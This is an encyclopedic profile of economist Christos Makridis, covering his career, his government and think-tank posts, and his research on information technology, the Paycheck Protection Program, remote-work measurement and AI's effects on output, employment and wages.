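# Christos Makridis: Career, Research on AI and Work, and Public Writing

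## Education and government service

Christos Makridis is an American labor economist who studies how new technology changes jobs and pay. RePEc, an online index of economics research, lists affiliations with Arizona State University, Stanford and, for a small share, Columbia. Readers interested in AI turn to Makridis mainly for survey evidence on how American workers use it. Makridis's work on who gains when machines take over tasks goes back to a year in the White House and to papers on computers and wages from well before chatbots.

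### Arizona State and Stanford

The fullest account of Makridis's education is the 2024 version of Makridis's *Curriculum Vitae*. Makridis studied at Arizona State from 2009 to 2012, earning a bachelor's degree in economics with a minor in mathematics and a perfect grade average. Makridis was interested in the environment early on, and in 2012 graded for a course there in environmental and resource economics. The oldest article RePEc lists, from 2013, is about how the United States and Mexico govern shared water, and a 2015 Stanford discussion paper is about air quality.

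Makridis studied at Stanford from 2012 to 2018. His CV lists one doctorate, in management science and engineering, with a PhD minor and a master's degree in economics. His profile at The Conversation, a site where academics write for the general public, lists the same degrees. Several later biographies list "dual doctorates" instead.

Makridis's CV lists four advisers: Nicholas Bloom, Mark Duggan, Luigi Pistaferri and Amit Seru. Bloom later co-authored a working paper with Makridis that the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) lists among its own. SIEPR also gave Makridis a $25,000 dissertation fellowship in 2017–2018. The fellowship helped pay for *Work and Grow Rich* (2017), a draft on performance pay, so performance pay was very likely the dissertation's subject or a large part of it. Makridis thanks Bloom, Duggan and Pistaferri as advisers in that draft and in the 2018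 version for the 2019 meeting of the American Economic Association.

The draft starts from the growth of performance pay in the United States. Makridis counted workers as on performance pay if they ever received a bonus, tip or commission from the same employer. By this measure, their share of the workforce rose from 15% in 1970 to 50% by 2000. Using job changes to account for some of the differences between people, Makridis estimated that performance-pay workers earned 10% more than fixed-wage workers and worked 7% more hours. Fixed-wage workers' hours leveled off around age 30 and then fell, while performance-pay workers' hours leveled off around 40 and did not fall in the same way.

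Makridis's explanation was that a bonus rewards workers for long hours now and, later, for the skill those hours build. Makridis then used a simulation of working life, fitted to survey data on people who were young in 1979, to test policies including a 73% marginal tax rate that some economists had proposed. In the simulation, the tax reduced hours and weakened the incentive to build a career. The 10% figure does not isolate the effect of the contract, because people who expect to do well seek out jobs with bonuses. Makridis called the comparison of job moves only a partial solution to this problem.

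A footnote in the draft suggests that information technology may have helped performance pay spread by letting firms track what each worker produced. The paper that Makridis published in the year of the doctorate was entirely about information technology.

### Information technology and the shift out of manufacturing

In *Structural Transformation and the Rise of Information Technology* (2018), Giovanni Gallipoli, an economist at the University of British Columbia, and Makridis examined whether computers and the internet had sped up the long movement of American workers from manufacturing into services. The two trends rose together nationally, but that correlation was little evidence of cause, so they needed a measure that varied across jobs and places.

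They built a measure of each occupation's IT intensity from O*NET, a US Department of Labor survey in which workers rate the tasks, skills and knowledge their jobs require. They added up the scores on twelve items, including programming, technology design and analyzing data, averaged the totals over 2004 to 2016, and classified every occupation above the mean as IT-intensive. Then they matched the scores to census records of full-time workers from 1970 to 2015.

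The share of workers in IT-intensive jobs rose from roughly 34% in 1970 to 44% in 2015, and the earnings premium of those jobs over all others grew from 48% to 66%. Productivity, measured as inflation-adjusted value added per hour, rose from $9.43 in 1950 to over $57 in 2010 in IT-intensive services, and from $19.40 to $83 in IT-intensive manufacturing. Sectors with little IT work grew slowly.

Gallipoli and Makridis found that the extra hourly wage premium for college graduates in IT-intensive jobs rose from 4% in 2005 to 6.5% in 2016, although with wide margins of error. Other economists had reported that the wage premium for a college degree stopped growing after 2000, which is still disputed.

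To study the link with manufacturing, they compared counties between 1980 and 2015. In the raw data, each percentage-point gain in a county's share of IT-intensive employment was associated with a 0.67-point fall in its manufacturing share. The figure was 0.35 when they compared each county with its own past and controlled for wages, education and demographics. In case shrinking factories were raising the IT share rather than the reverse, they also used each county's 1980 IT share to predict its later share. This gave an estimate of 0.37 when they held the county's 1980 demographics constant and 0.67 when they did not. They declined to take a strong causal stance, which is reasonable given how much the last estimate depends on the demographic controls.

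They also estimated how easily employers can swap one kind of worker for the other. In their model, output comes from IT-intensive labor *I* and other labor *N*:

Output = [α·*I*^ν + (1 − α)·*N*^ν]^(1/ν)

Here α is the weight of IT-intensive labor, and ν determines how well one kind of labor replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ν). Their estimates of 1.6 in manufacturing and 1.3 in services imply that the two kinds of labor are substitutes, but far from perfect ones. When IT-intensive labor becomes 1% more expensive relative to other labor, employers cut its relative use by 1.6% in manufacturing and 1.3% in services.

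The index's scores date from 2004 onward, but the authors applied them back to 1970. They found that scores from 2004–2005 account for 79% of the variation in scores a decade later, which is reassuring for that decade, but they acknowledged that the 1980s remain untested. The index is also very broad. It includes quality control and managing material resources, and 42% of the people in the sample count as IT workers, compared with 7% under an older measure of high-tech work based on the share of scientists, engineers and technicians in an industry. Some of the "IT premium" may therefore be a premium for analytical work in general, though a smaller premium remained when the authors controlled for other task demands.

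Gallipoli and Makridis published the paper in the *Journal of Monetary Economics*, alongside a discussion by Benjamin Pugsley. In *Comment on "Structural transformation and the rise of information technology"*, Pugsley (2018) found the evidence on productivity within sectors compelling but saw limits to what it can show about the whole economy, because national productivity can grow more slowly than productivity within sectors if workers move to less productive ones.

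### A year at the Council of Economic Advisers

In July 2018 Makridis joined the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), which Congress created in 1946 to give the US president economic analysis. It is led by a chairman, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and two other appointed members. A few chief economists and a research staff work under them, writing memos on new data, preparing briefings and public reports, and helping produce the forecasts used in the president's budget.

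The Council of Economic Advisers (2018) listed Makridis on its 2018 staff as "Economist; Labor, Emerging technology, Cybersecurity." Of the 23 research staff, ten were senior economists, and only Makridis had the plain title "Economist." The Council of Economic Advisers (2019) divided the next year's list into senior and junior staff and placed its one plain "Economist," Julia Tavlas, among the juniors. Tavlas had been a "Staff Economist" the year before, so the title probably ranked one level above that and below senior economist. Makridis is not on the 2019 list, which fits the end date of August 2019 on the CV.

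Several later biographies say Makridis led or managed the Council's work on cybersecurity, technology and space. The 2018 list gives cybersecurity and technology as his fields, but does not list space for anyone. It also lists cybersecurity for Anna Scherbina, a senior economist. The titles do not show who ran each project from day to day, or that Makridis was the most senior economist working on cybersecurity.

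### The 2019 chapter on AI

The Council of Economic Advisers' long treatment of AI from that period is *Adapting to Technological Change with Artificial Intelligence while Mitigating Cyber Threats*, chapter 7 of the 2019 *Economic Report of the President*. The chapter lists no authors, but Scherbina contributed to it, according to Brandeis International Business School's *How bad are cyberattacks for the economy*. Its references include four papers by Makridis and various co-authors, among them the one with Gallipoli. This would be expected if Makridis helped draft the chapter, but it does not establish that he did.

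Much of the chapter examines whether an industry ends up employing fewer people when a machine lets it make the same output with fewer workers. The Council of Economic Advisers separated two effects. Each unit of output needs less labor, which cuts jobs. But each unit also costs less to make, so the price falls and customers buy more, which adds jobs. Which effect is larger depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%.

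Suppose, as in a simple textbook model, that each worker produces *A* units and competition makes the price fall in proportion as *A* rises. If the price elasticity of demand is ε, employment changes in proportion to *A*^(ε − 1). Doubling productivity then reduces employment by 29% if ε is 0.5 and increases it by 41% if ε is 1.5. The threshold is an elasticity of exactly 1, at which employment doesn't change.

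The Council used agriculture as its example of inelastic demand. People do not eat twice as much when food costs half as much, and farming's share of American employment fell from 41% to 2% between 1900 and 2000 while its productivity rose sharply.

The Council introduced autonomous vehicles as the opposite case, but its worked example was ride-hailing. A smartphone app replaced taxi dispatchers, rides became cheaper, and the number of people driving passengers rose, with 460,000 drivers joining Uber alone in three years. The Council inferred that demand for rides is price elastic and presented ride-hailing as an early form of the service that self-driving cars would later provide. The inference about demand is reasonable, but the extension to self-driving cars is much weaker because the app replaced dispatchers, not drivers. More rides create more driving jobs only if the rides need drivers.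 With self-driving cars, the remaining work would be in areas such as maintenance and support, however elastic the demand, and the chapter gives no estimate of those jobs. It does repeat an earlier Council figure of roughly 364,000 self-employed drivers at risk from the change.

On wages the Council was optimistic about the long run and less so about the years before it. It expected three phases:

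- Before AI arrives, firms set up in anticipation of it and need people to do the work in the meantime, so real wages are somewhat high.
- When AI arrives, workers compete with it for jobs and real wages fall.
- As businesses expand to use the new technology, real wages rise above where they began.

The last step rests on a model of investment that treats AI as capital, like a machine or a building. When AI becomes more productive, its owners at first earn unusually high returns, partly at the expense of labor income. These returns attract more investment, and the added capital brings the return back down to its normal level. The economy now produces more, the owners of capital earn only the normal return on each unit, and the rest of the gain goes to workers. The Council cited historical evidence that over a century or more, real wages had risen more than fivefold while the return to capital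 stayed almost constant. It also accepted that labor's share of income could fall even as wages rose, because capital income would grow proportionally more.

According to the chapter, the result fails if AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, because labor then gains nothing. The Council ruled this case out using the principle of comparative advantage. In its example, a shop has machines that arrange displays ten times better than people and do everything else twenty times better. The owner should still give the displays to people, because each hour a machine spends on them is an hour lost to work where its advantage is greater.

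That secures people a task but not a good wage. If a machine-hour costs the shop $50 and the machine arranges displays ten times as fast as a person, the owner will pay a person at most $5 an hour to do it, and less as machines get cheaper. Cheaper goods could offset some or all of the loss, but comparative advantage alone cannot show that they would. The Council raised a similar worry, that the price of human work might fall until people left the workforce, and answered that firms that rely on people would trade with firms that rely on machines. This explains why people would still have work to do, but not what it would pay. The Council's empirical support was a 2018 finding, which predates generative AI, that most occupations had some tasks suited to machine learning and few, if any, had only such tasks. The Council also said only that the middle phase would last "a span of years," although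 its length is most of what matters to a mid-career worker.

The other half of the chapter covered cyberattacks. The 2018 report, for which Scherbina wrote the cybersecurity chapter, had estimated that they cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. The new chapter added data from the security firm Rapid7 on whether Fortune 500 companies used DMARC, a basic safeguard against forged email. The share without it ranged from 40% in business services to 93% in chemicals. Since such well-funded companies were unlikely to lack money or information, the Council suspected that poor incentives for managers were the cause.

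The chapter recommended retraining workers through flexible programs not tied to particular industries, and being slow to regulate AI. It rejected a universal basic income on the ground that it would discourage work. It cited the paper by Gallipoli and Makridis as evidence that the labor market was rewarding digital skills. The chapter came from an office of the Trump administration and promotes that administration's programs throughout, so its policy passages are best read as advocacy. Its economic analysis of prices and wages can be judged separately.

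### The Department of Veterans Affairs

Makridis returned to Arizona State as a faculty member later in 2019. In January 2020 he also became a senior adviser at the National Artificial Intelligence Institute, the office for AI research and development at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. His 2024 CV still listed that post as current.

His research there shifted from labor markets to health care. Makridis lists ten peer-reviewed papers from 2020 to 2024 under the heading of AI and veterans, nine of them written with Gil Alterovitz. Much of the early work was about COVID-19. A 2020 conference paper used AI to predict outcomes of the disease from social and demographic data. In 2021, Makridis, Tim Strebel, Vincent Marconi and Alterovitz published *Designing Covid-19 Mortality Predictions to Advance Clinical Outcomes* in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*. Another 2021 paper applied AI to early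 warning scores, which hospitals use to spot patients who are getting worse.

A second group of papers dealt with the ethics of using AI in research on people. *Ethical Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Makridis, Seth Hurley, Molly Klote and Alterovitz, covers health research with veterans. Makridis, Klote, Alterovitz and six others published a 2023 article in *Frontiers in Computer Science* on the ethical review of studies that use AI on human subjects. Makridis also continued to work on labor economics. In a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Labor Research*, he and Barry Hirsch examined whether employers reward military experience more or less than civilian experience.

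## University, Gallup and think-tank posts, and companies

Makridis has usually held several posts at once. His CV lists eight for December 2020: two at Arizona State and one each at Stanford, MIT, Baylor University, Gallup, the online-course company DataCamp and the Department of Veterans Affairs. Most were affiliations rather than full-time jobs.

A non-resident fellow has a formal tie to a university or think tank but works mainly elsewhere. Such posts are often unpaid, or pay a fee for particular pieces of work. MIT and Stanford research centers on the digital economy have both given Makridis the title "digital fellow". In practice, a digital fellow has been much like a non-resident fellow, a researcher with a main post elsewhere who joins the center's projects. An associate research professor is usually an employee. American universities hire research professors mainly to do research,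 typically on fixed-term contracts outside the tenure system, and "associate" is the middle of three ranks.

Makridis's CV and biographies list titles but not pay or hours, so the last column below is a judgment from the titles.

| Organization | Post | Dates | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy | Digital fellow | March 2018 – April 2021 | Affiliation |
| Harvard Kennedy School, Cyber Security Project | Non-resident fellow | March 2018 – June 2020 | Affiliation |
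| Baylor University, Institute for Studies of Religion | Non-resident fellow | From December 2018 | Affiliation |
| Gallup | Senior adviser | August 2019 – June 2023 | Part-time |
| Gallup | Senior researcher | By 2026 | Employment |
| Arizona State University | Assistant research professor | November 2019 – August 2023 | Employment |
| Arizona State University | Associate research professor | From September 2023 | Employment |
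| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Digital fellow | From August 2020 | Affiliation |
| Manhattan Institute | Adjunct fellow | July 2021 – October 2022 | Affiliation |
| University of Nicosia | Adjunct and visiting faculty | From February 2022 | Part-time |
| Vienna University of Economics and Business | Professor, Executive Academy | From November 2023 | Part-time |
| Heritage Foundation | Senior research fellow | By January 2025 | Employment |
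| Heritage Foundation | Acting director, Center for Data Analysis | By March 2026 | Employment |
| Reason Foundation | Senior fellow | Undated | Affiliation |

Sources dated 2026 confirm five of these ties. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026), a working paper dated April 24, lists his affiliations as Gallup, Arizona State, Nicosia and Stanford. Heritage Foundation's *Contributors* (2026), dated June 23, lists him as acting director. So all five are probably still current in late 2026. Baylor and Reason also list him, but without dates.

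### Arizona State and the Paycheck Protection Program

Makridis's post at Arizona State is in the W. P. Carey School of Business. Since December 2020 he has also been a research affiliate of the university's center on how people work with AI and robots. Gallup's *Christos Makridis*, a biography for a 2026 event, shortens his Arizona State title to "associate professor," which at an American university usually means a tenured post.

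One major study from these years concerns the Paycheck Protection Program, which the US government started on April 3, 2020 to keep small businesses from laying people off during the pandemic. Firms, generally those with 500 or fewer employees, applied through commercial banks for forgivable loans to cover wages and some fixed costs. Congress authorized $349 billion at first, and the program had lent more than $500 billion within four months.

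Granja, Makridis and colleagues (2022), in *Did the paycheck protection program hit the target?*, examined whether the program's loans reached the areas that needed them most. They combined records of every loan with near-real-time data on hours and headcount from Homebase, which makes scheduling software for small businesses. They then compared lending in each area with the damage before the program began, measured by lost working hours, lost employees, business shutdowns, infections and deaths. They found no evidence that harder-hit areas received more. If anything, the early loans went to areas that had suffered less, and over both rounds of funding the correlation between lending and damage was about zero.

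Part of the explanation was that the program was open to almost any small firm, whether or not it had lost business. Another part was that banks had to enter each application into a government portal, so those with more loan-processing staff, and those that already worked with the Small Business Administration, got money out faster. Banks under formal enforcement actions did not receive automatic approval to lend and started late.

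These differences also let Granja and colleagues estimate how the loans affected jobs. They rated each bank by comparing its share of the program's lending with its usual share of small-business lending, then rated each area by the banks that had branches there. Two similar areas could receive different amounts simply because different banks served them. Just comparing areas with many loans to areas with few would have been misleading, because the pandemic had not hit them equally hard. The method works only if branch locations had no other connection to changes in local employment, and the researchers supported this assumption by checking trends from before the program.

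They found no substantial effect on local employment in the first round and modest effects in the second. Over the first five months, the program raised employment among eligible firms by about 4%, at a cost of at least $175,000 for each job kept for a year. More than 90% of the jobs it supported would have survived without it. Many firms saved the money or spent it on loan payments and other non-wage costs.

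The money was not necessarily wasted. Granja and colleagues found suggestive evidence that areas with better-performing banks had fewer permanent closures, so some benefits may have come after the five months they measured. The Homebase data also come mostly from shops, restaurants and similar businesses, although county data on unemployment claims and business revenue also showed only limited effects. Michael Faulkender and co-authors based their estimates on community banks' faster lending and found large employment effects. Granja and colleagues argued that such studies differ mainly in how well they account for the early money going to places in less trouble.

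The finding about targeting has more support than any single estimate of jobs saved. Autor, Cho and colleagues (2022) also judged the program "essentially untargeted" in *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program*. They blamed a lack of the administrative systems that other rich countries used to direct aid to firms in financial distress.

### Stanford and the count of remote workers

Makridis became a digital fellow at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab in August 2020. The lab's *Christos A. Makridis* lists remote work and AI as his subjects there. The remote-work project dealt with a disagreement between surveys over how many people worked remotely. In late 2020 the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, put the share at about 22%, while several private surveys found far higher shares.

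For *How Many Americans Work Remotely?* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Horton, Makridis and four colleagues worked with Gallup to survey 6,672 adults in October and November 2020, 623 of them by mail. The Stanford lab and the Smith Richardson Foundation paid for the survey. Among people who had stayed employed through the pandemic, 31.6% always worked from home and 21.9% sometimes did, a total of 53.5%. Before February 2020, 8% had always worked from home.

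This left a gap of 31.5 percentage points with the government figure, which the researchers attributed mostly to the wording of the question. The government survey asked whether people were working remotely because of the pandemic, so someone who had worked from home for years could truthfully answer no. In the researchers' survey, 25.3% of workers had worked from home at least once a month before the pandemic. Excluding them lowers the remote share to 28.2%, which closes about 80% of the gap.

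That calculation may overstate how much the wording mattered. Someone who worked from home once a month in 2019 and every day in October 2020 could reasonably have answered yes to the government's question, but the subtraction counts that person as a no. The exact share does not affect the paper's broader point that a question about change since the pandemic cannot measure the total number of remote workers.

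Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested other explanations:

- **Occupations:** When they weighted their sample to match the government survey's mix of occupations, the share working from home fell from 51% to 43%. This accounts for over a quarter of the gap on that comparison. It overlaps with the effect of the wording, so the two cannot simply be added.
- **Web and mail:** Only 6.3% of employed people who answered by mail always worked from home, compared with 31.4% of those who answered online. Since mail respondents were 6.5% of the employed sample, leaving them out would have raised the estimate by (0.314 − 0.063) × 0.065, or about 1.6 points.
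- **Self-employment:** Another government survey, the American Time Use Survey, left out the self-employed in its questions on working from home. This lowered its estimate of remote work before the pandemic by around 3 points, so studies that start from that estimate can overstate the later growth.

Brynjolfsson, Horton and colleagues warned that researchers who use the Current Population Survey figures could undercount remote work by up to 25 points. The journal version appeared in the *Review of Income and Wealth* in October 2025 with the same main figures.

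### Columbia and other universities

The dates of Makridis's Columbia post are harder to establish than those of his other university ties. His website, in *About Christos A. Makridis*, lists a past post as adjunct associate research scholar at Columbia Business School's Chazen Institute, but his 2024 CV omits it. The post had ended by July 2024, when a biography that the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, had online listed it as a past role. Its start date is unclear. The CV does list an earlier link to Columbia, a $10,000 grant for cybersecurity research in 2016–2017 through the School of International and Public Affairs.

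RePEc still gives Columbia a weight of 6%, with 47% each for Arizona State and Stanford. Authors maintain their own RePEc profiles, and the site uses these weights to divide credit for their research among institutions. The weights do not measure working time or pay. The profile also places Makridis in Stanford's economics department, but the only current Stanford post on the CV is at the Digital Economy Lab.

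Chicago Booth called him "MIT's Christos Makridis" in *Small-Business Loans Didn't Reach Their Targets*, an article on the loan study. MIT was one of his affiliations until April 2021, but his faculty post was at Arizona State.

Makridis has taught token economics, the study of incentives built around digital tokens, at Nicosia since 2022. Makridis began teaching advanced data analytics at the Vienna business school in 2024, but that post may have ended, because a newer biography, Complexity Science Hub's *Christos A. Makridis*, does not mention it. That biography lists Makridis as associate faculty at the hub.

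### Gallup

Much of the data in Makridis's work on AI comes from Gallup, the polling and workplace research company. He was a senior adviser there from August 2019 to June 2023, a period that includes the remote-work survey. Gallup's 2026 event biography lists him as a senior researcher but gives no start date for that job.

Gallup's panel has about 100,000 members. Gallup recruits them by calling random telephone numbers or writing to random addresses, rather than letting volunteers sign up, and reaches members without email by phone or mail. This makes the panel more representative than a survey of people who happen to click on a link, but it does not correct for people who decline to answer. The remote-work survey had a response rate of 28%, and the results were weighted to correct for differences between respondents and the adult population.

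The panel is large enough to study fairly small groups of workers. One survey of employees in February 2026 reached 23,717 people, according to Andy Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* for Gallup. Gallup can also survey the same people repeatedly, which matters more for Makridis's kind of research. If workers who use AI are happier in their jobs, a researcher cannot tell from a single survey whether AI made them happier or whether happier workers are more willing to try it. With repeated surveys, the researcher can check whether the same person's satisfaction changes after they start using AI, which removes the influence of any trait that stays constant.

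In the 2026 working paper, Makridis used answers from more than 30,000 employees collected between 2023 and early 2026. He also looked at people who changed employers, since a move gives the same person new managers and new workplace rules. Neither comparison is as good as an experiment, because people choose when to take up AI and when to change jobs, and something else in their lives may have changed at the same time.

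The paper uses the Q12, Gallup's questions on how engaged people are in their work, with the company's permission. Others need Gallup's written consent to ask workers these questions, which makes it harder for outside researchers to repeat the study with a new sample. Makridis works for Gallup, which owns the data, as disclosed in the paper's author note.

### Think tanks

Makridis was a visiting fellow at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which works on national security, in May and June 2020. He was an adjunct fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, from July 2021 to October 2022.

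Makridis's role at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, appears more substantial. A Heritage staff page, *Christos Makridis*, online by January 2025, listed him as senior research fellow for economic policy in the Center for Data Analysis. By March 2026, Heritage listed him as the center's acting director.

The center does statistical work for the rest of the think tank. The Heritage Foundation's job notice, *Research Fellow, Center for Data Analysis*, describes modeling on taxes and spending, education, health, elections, family policy and energy, and especially on technology policy and the future of work, including AI. It says the analysis supports "Heritage's policy priorities." The fellow reports to the center's director, so Makridis's post includes managing researchers.

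At the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, Makridis is a senior fellow working on education, technology policy and economic issues.

These organizations' biographies of Makridis overlap only partly. Heritage's does not mention Arizona State or Gallup, and Gallup's and Reason's do not mention Heritage. The author note on one of his articles may therefore list only one or two of the posts he held when he wrote it. His website also lists an advisory role with the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and his speaker biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation lists a term membership of the Council on Foreign Relations.

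### Companies

Makridis's website names three businesses. What follows is his own description of them, which includes no founding dates, customers, revenue or other results.

- **Dainamic:** Makridis is founder and chief executive. The company offers data science and AI tools to small and mid-sized organizations, and *About Christos A. Makridis* calls it a financial technology service provider. It existed by July 2024, when the Complexity Science Hub's older biography mentioned it.
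- **Living Opera:** Makridis is co-founder and chief operating officer of this classical music multimedia company. It has an associated nonprofit, the Living Opera Foundation, which aims to expand and revitalize classical music and the fine arts. Makridis sits on the foundation's board.
- **CM Culture Management:** Makridis is founder and chief executive. The company manages artists and does "cultural placemaking," which generally means using arts and culture to make a place more attractive.

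Living Opera appears to have existed by late 2021. An author biography under the company's name, Finance Magnates' *Christos Makridis*, lists the Manhattan Institute and DataCamp posts as current, and the CV shows Makridis holding both at the same time only between July and December 2021. But Makridis's biographies are not always up to date. The one from July 2024 still listed the Manhattan Institute post, almost two years after its end date in the CV.

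The newer Complexity Science Hub biography mentions Living Opera and its foundation but not the other two companies. Those companies may still be operating, since short biographies leave out a lot.

Makridis has also published research on topics related to these businesses, though the CV does not connect any of it to the companies. The CV lists a 2023 paper on what artists earn in the United States, a 2024 paper with Jonathan Kuuskoski on whether teaching artists about entrepreneurship affects their careers, and several papers on blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies. One of the blockchain papers, written with Michael Froewis, Kiran Sridhar and Rainer Boehme, examines cryptocurrency exchanges that run without a central operator.

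## Research on AI, jobs and output

Makridis's main study of AI's effect on the economy is *AI, Output, and Employment* (2026), a working paper with Andrew Johnston, whom ProMarket lists as an associate professor of economics at the University of Texas at Austin. It examines the same question as the 2019 White House chapter, whether an industry that needs fewer people for each unit of output ends up employing fewer people. The paper found that, at least through 2024, sectors more exposed to AI produced more and employed at least as many people, but most of the extra income did not go to workers.

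### Exposure and the comparison between states

AI exposure is a score for how far AI could do, or help with, the tasks in an occupation, whether or not anyone uses it for them. In a widely used version by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task counts fully if GPT-4 alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, and counts half if GPT-4 would need additional software to do so. If 40% of an occupation's tasks count fully and 30% count half, its score is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

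Johnston and Makridis started from occupation scores built up from tasks, then used Census Bureau data from before the pandemic to see which occupations each industry employed in each state. A sector here means one industry in one state, such as oil in Texas, and its exposure is in essence an average over its workers:

Exposure = Σ (share of workers in occupation *o*) × (score of occupation *o*)

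If office jobs score 0.6 and field jobs score 0.1, an oil sector with 20% of its workers in offices has an exposure of 0.20, and one with 10% in offices has an exposure of 0.15. The score uses the workforce from before the pandemic so that later hiring doesn't change it. For a similar reason, Gallipoli and Makridis used 1980 job shares in their earlier study of computers.

The data on jobs and pay come from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, which covers over 95% of US employers, for 2017 to 2024. In outline, the model is:

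log(outcome) = *β*ₜ × exposure + state-industry effect + state-year effect + industry-year effect + error

The state-industry effect removes permanent differences, such as Texas always having a large oil industry. The state-year effect removes anything that affected the whole Texas economy in a given year, and the industry-year effect removes anything that affected oil producers everywhere, such as a jump in the oil price. The coefficient *β*ₜ then shows whether oil grew more by year *t* in states where its workforce was more exposed.

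This comparison is demanding and narrow. If software firms grew faster than restaurants nationwide, that difference would not contribute to the estimate. The study also cannot track workers who move from one sector to another.

### Output, jobs and pay

Makridis and Johnston wrote in ProMarket that one standard deviation more exposure, roughly the typical distance between a sector and the average, had raised output by about 10% by 2024. It had also raised employment by 3.9% and the wage bill, the total employers pay their workers, by 4.8%. The working paper's abstract gives a smaller output effect of 7%.

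The average combines two kinds of exposure with different results. Augmenting exposure comes from tasks where AI raises output only with a person's involvement. Where this exposure was higher, employment rose by about 4% and wages also rose. Automating exposure comes from tasks that AI can do alone. It had no significant effect on employment, but the wage bill fell slightly, which suggests lower pay per worker rather than layoffs.

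Makridis and Johnston used radiology as an example of augmentation. Software now flags anomalies in high-volume scans, while doctors still make the final diagnosis and talk to patients. US radiology residencies reached a record 1,451 positions in 2025. The example shows that a profession can grow while software takes over some of its tasks. Much of that software is older image-recognition technology, so the example is not evidence about generative AI.

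For hourly wages, Makridis and Johnston used individual records from the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. Wage effects appeared in 2022, a year after those on output and employment, and reached 1.0–1.1% by 2023–2024. College graduates gained 1.4%, against 0.46% for other workers. Workers aged 22–30 gained 1.4%, against 0.95% for those aged 31–65, and women gained slightly more than men. The estimates were much larger when Makridis and Johnston did not restrict the comparison to people in the same occupation. They took this to mean that part of the gain came from people moving into better-paid occupations.

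Makridis and Johnston ranked states by how often workers changed jobs in 2016–2019, before the new tools arrived. The employment gains were concentrated in high-turnover states and were effectively zero in low-turnover ones, where wage gains were smaller but still present. This also fits their account that AI creates jobs by drawing people into new roles. But high-turnover states differ from the others in many ways, including how fast they were already growing, so turnover may not be the reason.

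### How much of the gain goes to workers

Makridis and Johnston calculated that workers received about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. They assumed a 60% labor share, so a sector that produces $100 pays $60 of it to workers. With one standard deviation more exposure to AI, output rises to $110 and the wage bill to $62.88, which gives workers $2.88 of the extra $10.

They also wrote that the labor share falls by "five percentage points," but their own figures give a fall of 2.8 points, from 60% to 57.2% (62.88/110). That is a 4.7% decrease in the share, so the article very likely reports a five percent fall as five points. The working paper's abstract mentions a decrease in the labor share but doesn't give its size.

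The 29-cent figure depends heavily on the output estimate. If output rose by 7%, the figure in the abstract, and the wage bill still rose by 4.8%, workers would get 41 cents of each extra dollar, much closer to their usual 60 cents. The labor share would then fall by only 1.2 points.

The article's figures imply that output per worker rises by about 6% (1.10/1.039 − 1) and pay per worker by about 1%. The pay figure is close to the hourly wage estimate, which comes from a separate survey, so the study's pay estimates are consistent with each other. The article describes all output that does not go to workers as profit, but part of it replaces worn-out equipment or pays for rent and interest.

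The 2019 White House chapter predicted that the owners of AI would gain first and workers later. Makridis and Johnston left open whether the present division of gains is such an early phase or will last longer.

### Why the effects begin in 2021

The effects on output and employment start in 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Makridis and Johnston attributed the early effects to tools businesses already had, including GitHub Copilot for programmers, Jasper for marketing copy and Microsoft products built on GPT-3. They also cited a 139% rise in venture capital investment in AI startups in 2021.

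This is the weakest part of the study. Copilot was only in a limited preview in 2021, and venture funding of all kinds boomed that year. Makridis reports that only 9.7% of employees in a 2023 Gallup survey used AI daily or a few times a week, even though ChatGPT had become famous by then. It is hard to see how even fewer users could have noticeably changed the output of whole sectors two years earlier.

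The pandemic could also explain the results. A sector scores high on exposure mainly because it employs many people at desks, and those people could also work from home. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists suitability for remote work and pandemic over-hiring among the differences between occupations that researchers could mistake for an effect of AI. The controls account for any shock that hit a whole state or a whole industry, but not for one that favored the more office-based part of an industry, such as oil company headquarters over drilling sites. Data back to 2017 can show whether exposed and unexposed sectors were already diverging before the pandemic, but not whether the pandemic caused them to diverge.

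AI's effect on national productivity is also hard to isolate. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, notes that US output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and by about 2.2% a year from mid-2022. He considers AI unlikely to be the only initial cause because the pickup began when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. A rise in job changes and new businesses during the pandemic fits the timing better. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that productivity grew faster in industries with more AI adoption, but that adoption explained little of the overall shift.

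AI may still have had an effect in the later years, when far more people were using it. But the 2024 estimates build on a divergence that began in 2021, and some of that divergence probably has other causes.

### Young workers and the Danish study

Studies based on AI exposure scores have variously found employment gains, losses and no effect. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* attributes this partly to different ways of calculating the scores. The best-known evidence of losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment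 in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

The gap was 15% in data through July 2025 and has widened since. It comes mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these as descriptive facts, not as an estimate of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Some of the divergence also predates ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March–April 2022 and then fell sharply, so employment may have followed a hiring slump that was already under way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that exposed occupations had only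 returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap kept growing long after interest rates peaked. Because the pandemic and generative AI arrived close together, AI's effect is hard to isolate both in studies that find gains and in those that find losses.

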